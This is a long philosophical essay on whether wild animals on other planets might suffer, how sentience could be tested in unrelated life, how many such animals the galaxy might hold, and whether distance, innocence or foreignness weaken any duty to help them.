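Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one unless they have another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments that used this habit to measure how much a crab will give up to escape an electric shock. In one experiment, some crabs occupied shells of a species they like and others occupied shells of a species they like less. The experimenters shocked each crab inside its shell repeatedly, raising the voltage each time. Crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the less preferred ones at 14.99. But *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025) notes that the voltage at which crabs first flinched was the same in both kinds of shell. This suggests that crabs flinch by reflex but decide whether to leave based partly on the shell's value.

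In a later experiment, 41% of the crabs abandoned their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% with no added smell. Crabs that had received shocks a day earlier also inspected a new shell less thoroughly before moving in, as if they had come to value the old one less. Elwood calls all this "consistent with" pain but not proof of it.

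Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, have since found a trade-off in shore crabs, which are true crabs. After strong shocks in a dark shelter, the crabs were less likely to go back in, especially when the light outside was dim. This is evidence for the trade-off criterion in true crabs, where Birch's team had found little.

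The work on wound care is more contested. In 2008, Barr and others brushed one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns with either water or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then applied acid, caustic soda, water or a pinch. The prawns rubbed and groomed the treated antenna after the acid and the caustic soda, but less if they had received benzocaine. Benzocaine didn't reduce the rubbing that followed a pinch. Two years later, Puri and Faulkes tried similar chemicals on three other species and saw no extra grooming. Elwood replies that they used a different design and only 17 to 24 animals per analysis. The criticism is fair, but he helped to run the original study, and a large replication by another laboratory would be more convincing.

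### Which markers would work on unrelated life

Now suppose that a probe has landed among organisms that move about and have no ancestor in common with anything on Earth.

Anatomy is the least helpful evidence of whether alien organisms suffer. A biologist can identify a crab's nerve cells because they resemble other animals' nerve cells, but on another planet, investigators would first have to work out which tissue carries signals. They might eventually find receptors that respond only to damage, and a place where signals from several senses meet. Neither finding would be enough to show suffering, since a severed octopus arm has such receptors and a machine can combine information from different senses.

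Drug responses have already misled people about crustaceans. Morphine reduced the reactions of mantis shrimps and one species of crab to electric shocks, and reviewers took this as a sign of pain. When Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs, it mostly stopped them from walking and did not change their reactions to shocks or to acid in a leg. Elwood concludes that criteria for pain should leave out physiology that may be peculiar to one group of animals, but admits that if morphine had worked, people would have cited it as evidence of pain. An alien body might have nothing for morphine to act on.

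The test of whether animals seek painkillers can be made more general. Investigators would need to block the damage signal, perhaps with a local chemical or cold, and could then see whether injured animals go out of their way to get the blocker while uninjured ones ignore it. Birch's team finds this criterion the most compelling on its own, and it doesn't depend on what the blocker is made of. Finding a blocker that doesn't also sedate the animal could take years.

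Wound care as a sign of suffering applies fairly well to alien animals, provided that they attend to the injured spot. Learning does too, but its simple forms are weak evidence. Jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, become more sensitive to a stimulus after earlier exposure to it, and people can form simple associations without being aware of them. Linking two events separated in time, or unlearning a rule when it is reversed, is more strongly tied to awareness in humans.

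In principle, trade-offs carry over best to alien animals, because any animal with more than one need has to choose between its needs. But they also require the most background knowledge. The hermit crab experiments worked because biologists already knew which shells the crabs prefer and how reluctant they are to leave them. Researchers would have to watch an alien animal for a long time to learn what it wants. The experiments also involve hurting animals that may feel pain. A long-running probe could avoid this by watching animals that have injured themselves.

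Even when a test for pain can be applied to aliens, its result is weaker evidence than it would be for animals on Earth. If an injured monkey guards its arm, the behaviour suggests pain partly because the monkey has inherited a nervous system much like ours. An alien's unfamiliar biology might produce the same behaviour without any feeling. Investigators could use kinship as evidence only once they had a good case that one alien species suffers, which they could then extend to its relatives on the same planet. Birch's team reasons this way when it treats findings on a few octopus species as evidence about the rest.

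Telescopes can't show whether alien organisms suffer. A gas in a planet's air is at most evidence of metabolism, and an ocean with only algae could give the same spectrum as one that also has fish.

### What to expect before looking

Without a landing, people have only general arguments about how common feeling is likely to be. Pearce, for example, suggests that feelings are an efficient way to control a moving body. On his HedWeb page he also asks whether aliens might be zombies, organisms that act as if they have feelings but have none. He notes that engineers can already give robots working equivalents of pleasure and pain without any "raw feels". He expects organic animals to be different, because once the molecular machinery behind pleasure and pain had arisen by chance in early life, natural selection would favor its use. He adds that alien feelings may be very unlike ours and perhaps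 more intense.

Pearce's robots are a problem for this argument, because a signal steers them without causing them pain. The argument also depends on organic chemistry readily producing feeling, and the only evidence for that comes from Earth.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, is more doubtful. He expects most alien life to resemble bacteria or plants, and he thinks even intelligent aliens might lack the kinds of emotions people care about. He still finds it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to evolve consciousness, because it seems useful for planning and self-modelling, but he wonders whether he simply can't imagine intelligence without it. These reasons apply less strongly to an animal that plans very little.

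Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, try to show that some aliens are conscious without relying on a theory of what consciousness is for. By consciousness they mean having any experience at all, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. They consider aliens whose goals, communication and cooperation are about as complex as those of humans, and assume that such beings evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or roughly once per billion galaxies. They argue that if humans were the only conscious beings of this complexity, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if Earth lay at the exact centre of the universe, and that we shouldn't assume such a privileged position without evidence, as astronomers have learned since Copernicus.

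This shows only that consciousness isn't extremely rare among such beings. If a tenth of them had it, humans wouldn't need much luck to be in that tenth. So Schwitzgebel and Pober add a principle of simplicity: if some sophisticated aliens are conscious and others aren't, there should be some striking difference between the two groups. Until someone finds such a difference in a particular species, people should presume that it is conscious. An apparent inability to learn flexibly, or the discovery that the aliens are solid wood inside, might cancel the presumption.

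Alien wild animals build nothing and send no messages, but Schwitzgebel and Pober extend the argument to them in two closing paragraphs. They say that if people are justified in regarding certain kinds of animal on Earth as conscious, similarly complex animals elsewhere deserve the same presumption. That seems reasonable, but it is weaker than the original argument in two ways. First, people know that they are conscious, but whether crabs are is still disputed, so the presumption that a crab-like alien is conscious can't be stronger than the case for crabs. Second, there is less luck to explain, because if humans are conscious, it is no surprise that their relatives are too.

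The octopus may be better evidence. Singer says its last common ancestor with people was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, before Earth had any minds, so minds have evolved here at least twice. If he is right, feeling is not a one-off accident. But nobody knows whether the worm felt anything. Both lineages also inherited nerve cells from it, so even two origins would not show how easily feeling arises in bodies without nerve cells.

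Some philosophers and scientists tie consciousness more closely to what a body is made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel discuss several of them in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, including Ned Block, Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Anil Seth. Much of that debate concerns a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. Critics object that no chip could do the same job, because neurons respond to substances like nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this but reply that it shows at most that humanlike experience needs humanlike cells, and an alien's experience need not be humanlike.

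How much these views threaten the case for alien feeling depends on which material they require. Block holds that the only sufficient reason to attribute consciousness to anything else is that it resembles humans at the right level of detail. On that view, clever behaviour would not be enough to show that an animal with strange chemistry is conscious. A theory that requires only metabolism would exclude computers but not living animals. Alien chemistry could well be strange, even if Pearce is right that life has to be carbon-based. Biochemists have found thousands of alternative sets of amino acids that do as well as ours on some measures, and life in clouds of sulfuric acid might build silicon into its carbon molecules.

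### Combining the evidence

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine a prior expectation with what they find. They multiply the prior odds that an organism is sentient by how many times more likely the finding is if the organism is sentient than if it isn't. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, a later text from the team behind the British review, similarly describes the eight criteria as lines of evidence that raise the probability of sentience.

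Suppose people give an alien grazer a 20% chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 4. They then find that it trades off safety against food, which they assume is four times as likely in sentient organisms as in non-sentient ones.

- After the first marker, the odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50%.
- After a second marker of the same strength, independent of the first, they are 1 × 4 = 4, or 80%.
- If the two markers share a cause, so that the second is only 1.2 times likelier in sentient organisms once the first is known, they are 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, or about 55%.

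The criteria are likely to share causes often. An animal that can put a value on each of its options will probably make trade-offs and also learn to avoid harm, and it might do both without feeling anything. In her foreword to the British review, Nicola Clayton similarly asks whether the two criteria that involve painkillers tend to go together. The more the criteria overlap, the more counting how many an animal meets will overstate the evidence.

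The estimated probability that an organism is sentient depends as much on the starting estimate as on the markers. If 80% of sentient organisms and 20% of the rest show each marker, someone who began at 2% would reach only about 25% after finding two fully independent markers. The dispute between Pearce, Tomasik and the others therefore affects the answer even after a successful landing. An animal that starts at 20% and clearly lacks a marker drops to about 6%, whereas one that nobody has tested stays at 20%.

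The figure of four is invented, and nobody could give a much better estimate, because measuring it would require one group of organisms known to be sentient and another known not to be. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare what people learn with and without awareness, but those results may not hold for a different kind of brain.

### Feeling, pain and a bad life

Even if good evidence made people 80% sure that the grazer has experiences, the grazer might never feel pain. The Copernican argument supports only experience of some kind, and an organism could see colours or sense warmth without minding anything. Pain has a sensory side, which registers the injury, and an unpleasant side, which makes it matter morally. Trade-offs and painkiller-seeking are useful evidence because they bear on the unpleasant side. An animal that felt no pain could still suffer in other ways,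 for example from hunger or fear.

Whether an organism's life is bad on balance is a separate question. A hermit crab that gives up a good shell to escape a shock ranks the two only relative to each other, so its choice can't show whether its life as a whole is better or worse than neutral. Shock experiments also don't measure how often crabs feel pain in the sea. To judge a life, observers would need to know how long its good and bad states last and how intense they are, which biologists can't yet measure in wild animals even on Earth.

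The probabilities multiply, so someone who is 80% sure that the grazer has experiences, 75% sure that it feels pain if it has experiences, and 50% sure that its life is bad if it feels pain should be 30% sure of all three.

### The costs of being wrong

If people wrongly decide that the grazers feel nothing, they may leave them to suffer, or mine the planet without considering them. The opposite mistake may lead people to spend a great deal and disrupt a biosphere to help organisms that can't benefit.

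On Earth, the usual advice is to lean towards protecting animals when it is unclear whether they can suffer. The British committee that helped bring the common octopus under animal research law in 1993 said the science was inconclusive and gave the octopus the benefit of the doubt. Birch's team recommended the same for all octopuses, squid, crabs and their relatives, but warned against assuming sentience in animals that have repeatedly shown no sign of it in careful studies. Singer would give equal weight to the interests of a possibly sentient being but discount them for the uncertainty, so a 55% chance of pain would count 55% as much as certain pain.

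These precautions mostly require people to stop doing something, such as tearing the claws off live crabs, and they do little harm if the animal feels nothing. Intervening on another planet could do far more harm. Suppose an intervention does good *G* if the animals are sentient and harm *H* if they aren't. It is worth doing, on average, only if the probability of sentience is above *H*/(*G* + *H*). That threshold is about 9% when the harm is a tenth of the good, and 75% when the harm is three times the good. A 55% chance of sentience could therefore justify keeping mining machines away from the grazers without justifying an attempt to remake their planet.

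If the doubt is about whether the grazers' kind of nervous system can produce feeling at all, then a 55% chance that they feel means a 55% chance that all of them do and a 45% chance that none do. Helping more of them doesn't lower the chance that the help is wasted.

The formula also assumes that the intervention does good if the animals are sentient. That may be a fair assumption if the intervention relieves pain, but ending a population does good only if the animals' lives are bad on balance. If their lives are good, ending the population does more harm if they are sentient, so more evidence that the grazers are sentient would strengthen the case against it.

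## How much of the suffering in the universe could belong to alien wild animals?

If alien wild animals are as common as some estimates allow, nearly all the natural suffering in the galaxy is theirs. If life or sentience is very rare, Earth may be the only planet in the galaxy where anything suffers. A rough estimate multiplies five quantities:

animal-years that people could affect = *N* × *L* × *S* × *A* × *Y*

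- *N* is the number of habitable planets that probes could reach.
- *L* is the chance that such a planet has life.
- *S* is the chance that a living planet has sentient animals.
- *A* is the number of those animals alive at one time.
- *Y* is the number of years they would continue without help.

The result is an amount of animal life. Converting it into suffering takes a further assumption about how much a typical animal suffers.

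### Planets that could support life

The usual estimate for our galaxy is 300 million potentially habitable planets. It is based on data from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which looked for planets by watching for the slight dimming of a star as a planet passed in front of it. According to NASA's *About Half of Sun-Like Stars Could Host Rocky, Potentially Habitable Planets*, this is the minimum, and it assumes that 7% of Sun-like stars have a rocky planet where water could be liquid. The average estimate in the same research was about 50%, which would mean about 2 billion planets.

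Other teams have used Kepler's data to reach very different rates. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that published estimates span two orders of magnitude, mainly because Kepler could only just detect planets like Earth. It had to observe a planet pass in front of its star three times, and a broken part ended the search after four years. Faults in its electronics also produced false signals that repeated about every 372 days, very close to the length of Earth's year. The rate also depends on how "Earth-size" is defined. In one analysis discussed in *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), lowering the minimum size from 0.75 to 0.5 of Earth's radius more than doubled the rate. A newer analysis, *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), allows for faint companion stars whose light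 can hide a small planet, and gives roughly 11 to 25 planets per hundred Sun-like stars, depending on the scenario.

All these planets are counted only because they are the right size and at the right distance from their stars. Fernandes and colleagues stress that such a planet may still be uninhabitable, for example because it has too little water, and that some habitable places may lie outside the usual zone. Animals may need more than microbes do. *Eta Earth Revisited II* (2025) counts only planets that could have air like Earth's, mostly nitrogen and oxygen with a little carbon dioxide. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* cites estimates that 0.5 to 2% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars could have such a planet, and that about one in ten thousand of those planets has such air. That leaves about 100,000 planets, and fewer if animals also need moving continents or a good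 balance of land and sea.

### From warm planets to animals

Life's early appearance on Earth may be only weak evidence that life starts easily. If intelligent observers usually take about four billion years to evolve, and a planet like Earth stays habitable for only five or six billion, observers will nearly always find that life on their planet started early, even if life rarely starts at all.

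*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) calculates how strong the evidence for a fast start to life is after accounting for this bias. On its main assumptions, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least *T*/2*t*, where *T* is the total time Earth can support life and *t* is the time before the first sign of it. If *T* is 5.3 billion years and the oldest fossils put *t* at 0.7 billion, the odds are about 4 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which cuts *t* to 0.2 billion and raises the odds to 13 to 1. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses a different method and gets a similar result, with a probability above 0.91 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets.

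Both results assume that fast and slow starts were equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against a fast start would still put them at about 77,000 to one against after seeing it. Researchers also disagree about how to include the bias in the calculation, though *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) argues that two of the rival formulas are compatible and differ only in what they treat as already known. Kipping adds that the new date may be wrong and that Earth's conditions may be rare. If they are rare, *L* could be close to 1 for the 100,000 planets with air like ours and tiny for the 300 million.

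We have even less evidence about *S*. Life on Earth is about four billion years old, but sentient animals have existed for only about half a billion. Kipping cites estimates that the biosphere has between 0.9 and 1.8 billion years left. So even if every living planet followed Earth's course, a visitor arriving at a random time while a planet has life would find sentient animals at most 27 to 38% of the time. If animals usually take longer to evolve than they did here, most living planets will never have any.

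### Animals per planet

Earth is the only guide to how many animals a planet might have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare several groups with the human population in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. The last column below applies their ratios to 8 billion people.

| Group | Number per human | Number alive at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 3–4 | 24–32 billion |
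| Farmed fish | about 13 | about 100 billion |
| Vertebrates, nearly all of them wild | about 10,000 | about 80 trillion |
| Insects and spiders | 100 million to 10 billion | about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

They also estimate that there are ten wild birds for every farmed bird and a hundred wild mammals for every farmed mammal. Most wild vertebrates are fish, which are hard to count. O'Brien (2024), a later paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, puts the number of vertebrates between 10 trillion and more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and mentions that bristlemouths, a group of small deep-sea fish, may alone number in the quadrillions. Counting insects as sentient would multiply *A* by between a thousand and ten million, so *A* depends more on which animals can feel than on exact population counts.

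O'Brien also converts population estimates into amounts of suffering. He supposes that 10 trillion animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each (suffering minus any enjoyment). That comes to about 19 million years of suffering per year, though he gives 18.2 million, a small error. Over a billion years, one planet would have about 19 quadrillion years of it. He considers this very conservative because he uses the lowest population estimate and many animals take longer than a minute to die. But the calculation assumes that the average wild animal's life is bad.

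### From three million planets to none

The table combines these figures under an optimistic and a pessimistic assumption about how common animals are. The probabilities used for life and for animals are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| | Animals common | Animals rare |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially habitable planets in the galaxy | 300 million | 300 million |
| Chance of life | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
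| Chance that a living planet has sentient animals | 1 in 10 | 1 in a thousand |
| Planets with sentient animals | 3 million | 0.3 |
| Animals per planet, at the low count for vertebrates | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Years remaining | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Animal-years | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Years of suffering, by O'Brien's measure | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

An average of 0.3 planets means about a 26% chance of at least one besides Earth. Because of the observer bias, Earth's existence does not rule out such a low average.

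Someone who thinks the two columns are equally likely should expect an average of 1.5 million planets with animals, but should also put the chance that there are none at about 37%. The average is a poor summary of this belief because almost all of it comes from the optimistic column. An estimate based on the 100,000 planets with air like Earth's falls between the two columns. If life is nearly certain on those planets and one in ten has animals, the galaxy has 10,000 planets with animals.

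### Only suffering within reach matters to a decision

There are far more habitable planets beyond our galaxy. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) estimates around 10¹⁸ habitable Earths in our past light cone, the region whose light has had time to reach us. Even with the pessimistic chances in the table, about a billion of them would have sentient animals. Most of the suffering in the universe therefore quite likely belongs to alien wild animals, unless civilizations elsewhere have created more.

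But if nothing people do can change an animal's life, its suffering gives them no reason to choose one action over another. The suffering can still be just as bad as suffering nearby, and someone may reasonably grieve over it.

Most of the 10¹⁸ are too far away to reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe extends about 46.5 billion light years in every direction, so the reachable part is (16.5/46.5)³, or about 4.5% of its volume. That share shrinks the longer people wait, and slower probes would reach less.

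Travel time matters much less within the galaxy. A probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would take about 10 million years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years. If animals on the far side would otherwise continue to exist for another billion years, the journey would take up only about 1% of the time in which people could help them, though animals that died before the probe arrived would be beyond help.

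By the time a probe reached a galaxy a billion light years away, many of the planets there that have animals today would have lost them, and others would have gained them. The mission would therefore mostly be for animals that have not yet evolved, on planets that nobody could identify before launch.

### The argument from numbers

*Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?*, a post for people who consider the long-term future a key moral priority, argues that animals are so numerous that their welfare dominates any calculation that adds up everyone's well-being. Some effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have extended this argument to other planets. They reason that if minds like ours have evolved elsewhere, alien wild animals probably vastly outnumber them.

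On Earth, vertebrates outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and many planets may have animals without ever having a civilization. But a civilization can spread to other planets, and it might create digital minds in far greater numbers than any biosphere could support. The argument that much of the universe's suffering could belong to alien wild animals is therefore stronger for the present than for the universe's whole future.

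In 2018, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that colonizing space would probably lead to endless conflict and vast suffering. He worried, among other things, that someone would create new biospheres full of "Darwinian misery". The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that if people stay on Earth and die out, wild animals will go on suffering there and on an infinite number of other planets.

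The reply shows that the universe would still contain suffering if people stayed at home. But an infinite number of planets would be out of reach whatever people chose, and colonists would reduce suffering on the planets they could reach only if they wanted to and knew how. Colonists who left alien animals alone and brought new ones from Earth would add to the suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to weigh the good that space colonists might do against the harm. They defend efforts to prevent human extinction, and they want to persuade even people who care mainly about reducing suffering and who might expect colonization to create more of it and little that they value. They argue that if the universe already contains a great deal that is bad, surviving humans may be able to relieve it. This argument covers more than alien animals, and the paper's own examples are stranger, including the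 possibility that basic physical processes matter morally.

Their estimate, which they call "wild guesses", runs as follows:

1. There is a 20% chance that the universe is already filled with beings or things that people would care about on reflection.
2. If it is, future people will spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad about it.
3. They will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on aims opposed to them.
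4. A unit of resources reduces existing harm as effectively as it creates new harm.

On these guesses, harmful aims take about 2.5% of the resources (1/40) and relief takes about 5% (20% × 25%), so people would relieve twice as much harm as they create. This is an upper bound, because there may not be enough harm within reach to use up the resources set aside to relieve it. That limit is serious if the harm is the suffering of alien wild animals, because even with 3 million animal planets in the galaxy, only about one star in 33,000 would have one.

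Critics consider the ratio of 40 to 1 too high. They think nobody should assume more than 10 to 1, because people who want life to flourish may unintentionally increase extreme suffering, for instance by helping alien populations grow. At 10 to 1, about 10% of the resources would create harm and only 4.5% would relieve it. The two shares are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the true ratio is above or below that. The critics still accept that the chance of rescuing alien animals counts somewhat in favour of human survival.

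### Tomasik's case that colonization would add more than it relieves

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik calls cosmic rescue missions "a nice idea" but expects other effects of colonization to outweigh them. More planets could support life than already have it, so there may be more places to spread suffering than to relieve it. Small capsules of microbes would also be easier to send than probes able to manage a biosphere. He doubts the public would support rescues, since environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone and others wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets.

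In the estimate above, habitable planets without sentient animals outnumber those with them by 99 to 1 in the optimistic column and by about a billion to 1 in the pessimistic column. Many of the planets without sentient animals may be poor places for animals, but simulating animals does not require a habitable planet. Tomasik thinks people could turn close to 100% of planets into computers that can run such simulations.

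His broadest argument is about energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres at a distance of about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance, which simplifies to

(6,371 / (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Photosynthesis stores roughly a thousandth of that energy in living matter, so life on Earth runs on less than one part in two trillion of the Sun's output. A civilization that captured all of a star's light would have about two trillion times as much energy as a biosphere like ours. Suppose every star had a planet full of suffering animals, and the civilization relieved them all. If its computers produced even a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the biospheres had, the total would still be about two million times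 larger than before.

This shows how much suffering a civilization could cause, but is weak evidence of how much it would cause. Computers may not feel anything, and if they can, designers could leave out the pain. The argument also concerns colonization as a whole. People who had already spread through the galaxy would still have to decide what to do about a particular planet of animals, and suffering in their computers would not make those animals' suffering any less bad.

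Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces. The figure is best read as his own judgement, since he did not calculate it from a model. It ignores happiness and anything else of value, as well as the effect of compromises between people who want to reduce suffering and people who want to settle space. He favours such compromises over trying to stop colonization.

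### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If animals are common in the galaxy, and funding research now has a one in a billion chance of eventually ending all their suffering, then by O'Brien's measure the research would prevent nearly 60 trillion years of suffering on average. Many people would still choose a programme certain to halve the suffering of wild vertebrates on Earth for a century, even though it would prevent about 950 million years of suffering, some 60,000 times less.

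The simplest view is that people should multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total, however small the probabilities. O'Brien reasons this way about wild animal suffering, writing that "even a slim chance of success has tremendous expected value". In one of his examples, someone lowers the chance that people spread animals to one other planet by 0.1%. By his count, that is worth as much as preventing all the suffering of animals exploited for food over more than a thousand years. Philosophers call the general view fanaticism, because it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain good. Its defenders reply that every alternative also has implausible implications.

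An alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Ćirković describes one such rule from the study of catastrophes, the "asteroid test", which accepts a risk from human activity if it is smaller than the largest natural risk, traditionally about one in a hundred million per year. A threshold keeps far-fetched possibilities from dominating the decision, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary. It also gives odd results when many people contribute to one project. If everyone ignores chances below one in a million, a thousand donors who could each add one in ten million to a mission's chance of success will all keep their money, although together they would have added one in ten thousand.

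Other philosophers put a limit on total value, so that each additional planet of suffering adds less badness than the one before. This keeps the stakes from growing without end, but it makes the importance of helping one planet depend on how many others are suffering, even in galaxies nobody can reach. If a billion planets already have suffering animals, relieving one more could count for almost nothing. That seems wrong, since the animals on that planet gain just as much from relief however many others are suffering.

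A more practical objection is that even if the multiplication is sound, the probabilities are doubtful. Ćirković warns that once people take very unlikely scenarios seriously, they can easily imagine others with the opposite implication. If the research has a one in a billion chance of ending the suffering and a two in a billion chance of doubling it, its expected effect is harmful, and nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. Small chances may still matter, but a case for acting on them needs some reason to think the expected effect is good rather than harmful.

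These problems mainly affect people deciding now whether to prepare for missions in the far future. Even if the chance that alien animals exist is not tiny, the chance that a particular decision today will help them probably is. If a probe had already found suffering animals and people had a well-tested way to help them, they would not need to know how many other planets had animals, because 10 trillion animals on that one planet would be reason enough to consider helping.

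## Do distance, innocence and foreignness weaken the duty?

People who found suffering animals on another planet could have a reason to consider helping without having a duty to help. They might deny the duty because the animals are very far away, because people did nothing to cause the suffering, or because the animals belong to a different species and a different tree of life. The same four cases can help us test each of these grounds, if we assume in all of them that there is good evidence that the animals suffer.

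- An untouched planet has native animals, and nothing from Earth has ever landed there.
- A seeded planet has animals that evolved from microbes people sent long ago.
- A mined planet has native animals that are losing their habitat to machines from Earth.
- On a fourth planet, native animals are drowning beside a landed probe. The probe didn't cause the flood, but it could pull them out.

### Distance

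Singer wrote his essay on famine relief, reproduced in full in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the person who needs help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger ten thousand miles away, and that anyone who thinks morality must be impartial can't discriminate against people merely for being far off. He allows that a helper may be better able to judge what a nearby person needs, but thinks fast transport and relief workers have largely removed this advantage. They haven't removed it for other planets, since a question sent to a planet 100 light years away would take 200 years to be answered. This delay gives us reason to doubt that help would work, but not to care less about the animals.

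In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that he knew of nobody who had disputed his claim about distance in itself. Frances Kamm disputed it in the same book. She compared two cases in which a visitor to a foreign country is the only person who can save one of many drowning children, by putting $500 into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out. The children are in a pond beside the visitor in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks the visitor has a stronger obligation to the nearby child, although the cost and the chance of success are the same.

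Her explanation starts from the idea that morality lets people give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. Someone who uses this permission may, in return, acquire a duty to look after what is closely connected with them, including "the area near her means". *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, points out that she offers this only as a possibility.

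Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, criticizes philosophers for measuring only the distance between the helper and the stranger, when a helper can also be near to or far from other things. This matters for space probes because a landed probe is a means of helping that is next to the animals while its owners are light years away. If the nearness of their equipment counts, landing a probe strengthens the owners' duty to help.

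The psychologists Nagel and Waldmann tested Kamm's cases in 2013. According to *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, people judged the obligation slightly stronger in the near case, but the difference came from how directly the helper was exposed to the victims' suffering. When that was equal, distance had no effect. People watching animals drown on the probe's camera would therefore probably feel more obliged to help them than to help a herd drowning off camera.

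An experiment about what moves people can't settle what they owe, but it can weaken Kamm's argument, which relies on an intuition about nearness. If that intuition is really about something else, the argument loses most of its support. According to the notes, Singer is wrong too, but this assumes that he argued from the difference in how people judge near and far cases. The criticism of Singer is less convincing because he argued from impartiality, and his argument would be just as strong if everyone judged the two cases alike.

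### Innocence

*Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), by the philosopher Clare Palmer, is probably the most careful defence of leaving wild animals alone. Palmer accepts that all sentient animals count morally and that people have duties not to harm them. But she argues that duties to assist arise when people have made an animal vulnerable or dependent. She contrasts neglected horses on an English farm with thousands of wildebeest that drowned crossing a river in Kenya. She thinks people owe help to the horses, because people bred and confined them, but not to the wildebeest.

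Palmer thinks people may often help wild animals but usually don't have to. *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*, O'Brien's Oxford thesis, overstates her position by listing her among those who would prohibit intervention completely. Other defenders of leaving nature alone make a separate argument, that its independence from people is valuable.

Palmer's view is harder to resist in space than on Earth. On Earth, a critic can say that humans have influenced nearly every animal, and O'Brien argues in the thesis that people have been morally entangled with wild animals since prehistory. Neither point applies to animals on an untouched planet. On the mined planet, Palmer's view would require the owners of the machines to help the animals they had displaced, and many of her opponents would agree. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, suggests that people with very different moral theories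 should all support reducing the suffering that humans cause to wild animals, if they can do so respectfully and effectively. But under Palmer's view, animals starving on another continent of the mined planet, for reasons unrelated to the mining, would still have no claim to assistance.

The usual reply is that if we have duties to help humans who suffer from natural causes, and we reject the view that only humans matter, then we have duties to help wild animals too (Moen 2016). Practical Ethics' *Should we intervene in nature to help animals* (2014) adds that natural events can harm an animal just as much as human actions can. Palmer can accept that and still say that the size of a harm doesn't determine who has to deal with it.

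Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, imagines an island whose rare plants and animals will soon be buried under lava. He expects many people would be eager to save some of them, although no human caused the eruption. Palmer can accept this too, because people may be eager to do something they have no duty to do.

Human victims are harder for her view to explain. She can say that people belong to a shared moral community, or that global institutions connect them even with distant strangers. But suppose the probe's camera showed a human child in the flood, the descendant of a lost expedition that had cut all ties with Earth. Nobody would check whether institutions connected us to the child before switching on the winch. If the child has a claim to rescue and the animal nearby has none, the reason must be that the child is human, since people didn't cause the child's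 danger.

### Foreignness

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), partly by imagining wise and benevolent aliens who decided, on impartial grounds, that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought that a human who weighed their case impartially would have missed the point, and that the right question would be which side one was on. He saw being human as a reason for people to care about someone, without appeal to intelligence or any other quality.

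The aliens in that story threaten humanity, but animals drowning beside a probe threaten nobody, so someone can be entirely on humanity's side and still rescue them. Parents may save their own child first, but they can't leave the neighbour's child in the water once theirs is safe. Loyalty can justify helping some before others when there isn't enough help for everyone, but it doesn't show that outsiders have no claim to help.

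In his Nautilus essay, Singer holds that suffering is equally bad whatever the sufferer's species or "planetary origins". He asks his students whether scientists could kill and dissect E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for fascinating research, and they unanimously say no. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that aliens don't matter at all. But E.T. is clever and friendly, and agreeing not to kill him requires very little of the students. For less intelligent aliens, Singer draws a comparison with human infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities, whose interests count whatever their abilities.

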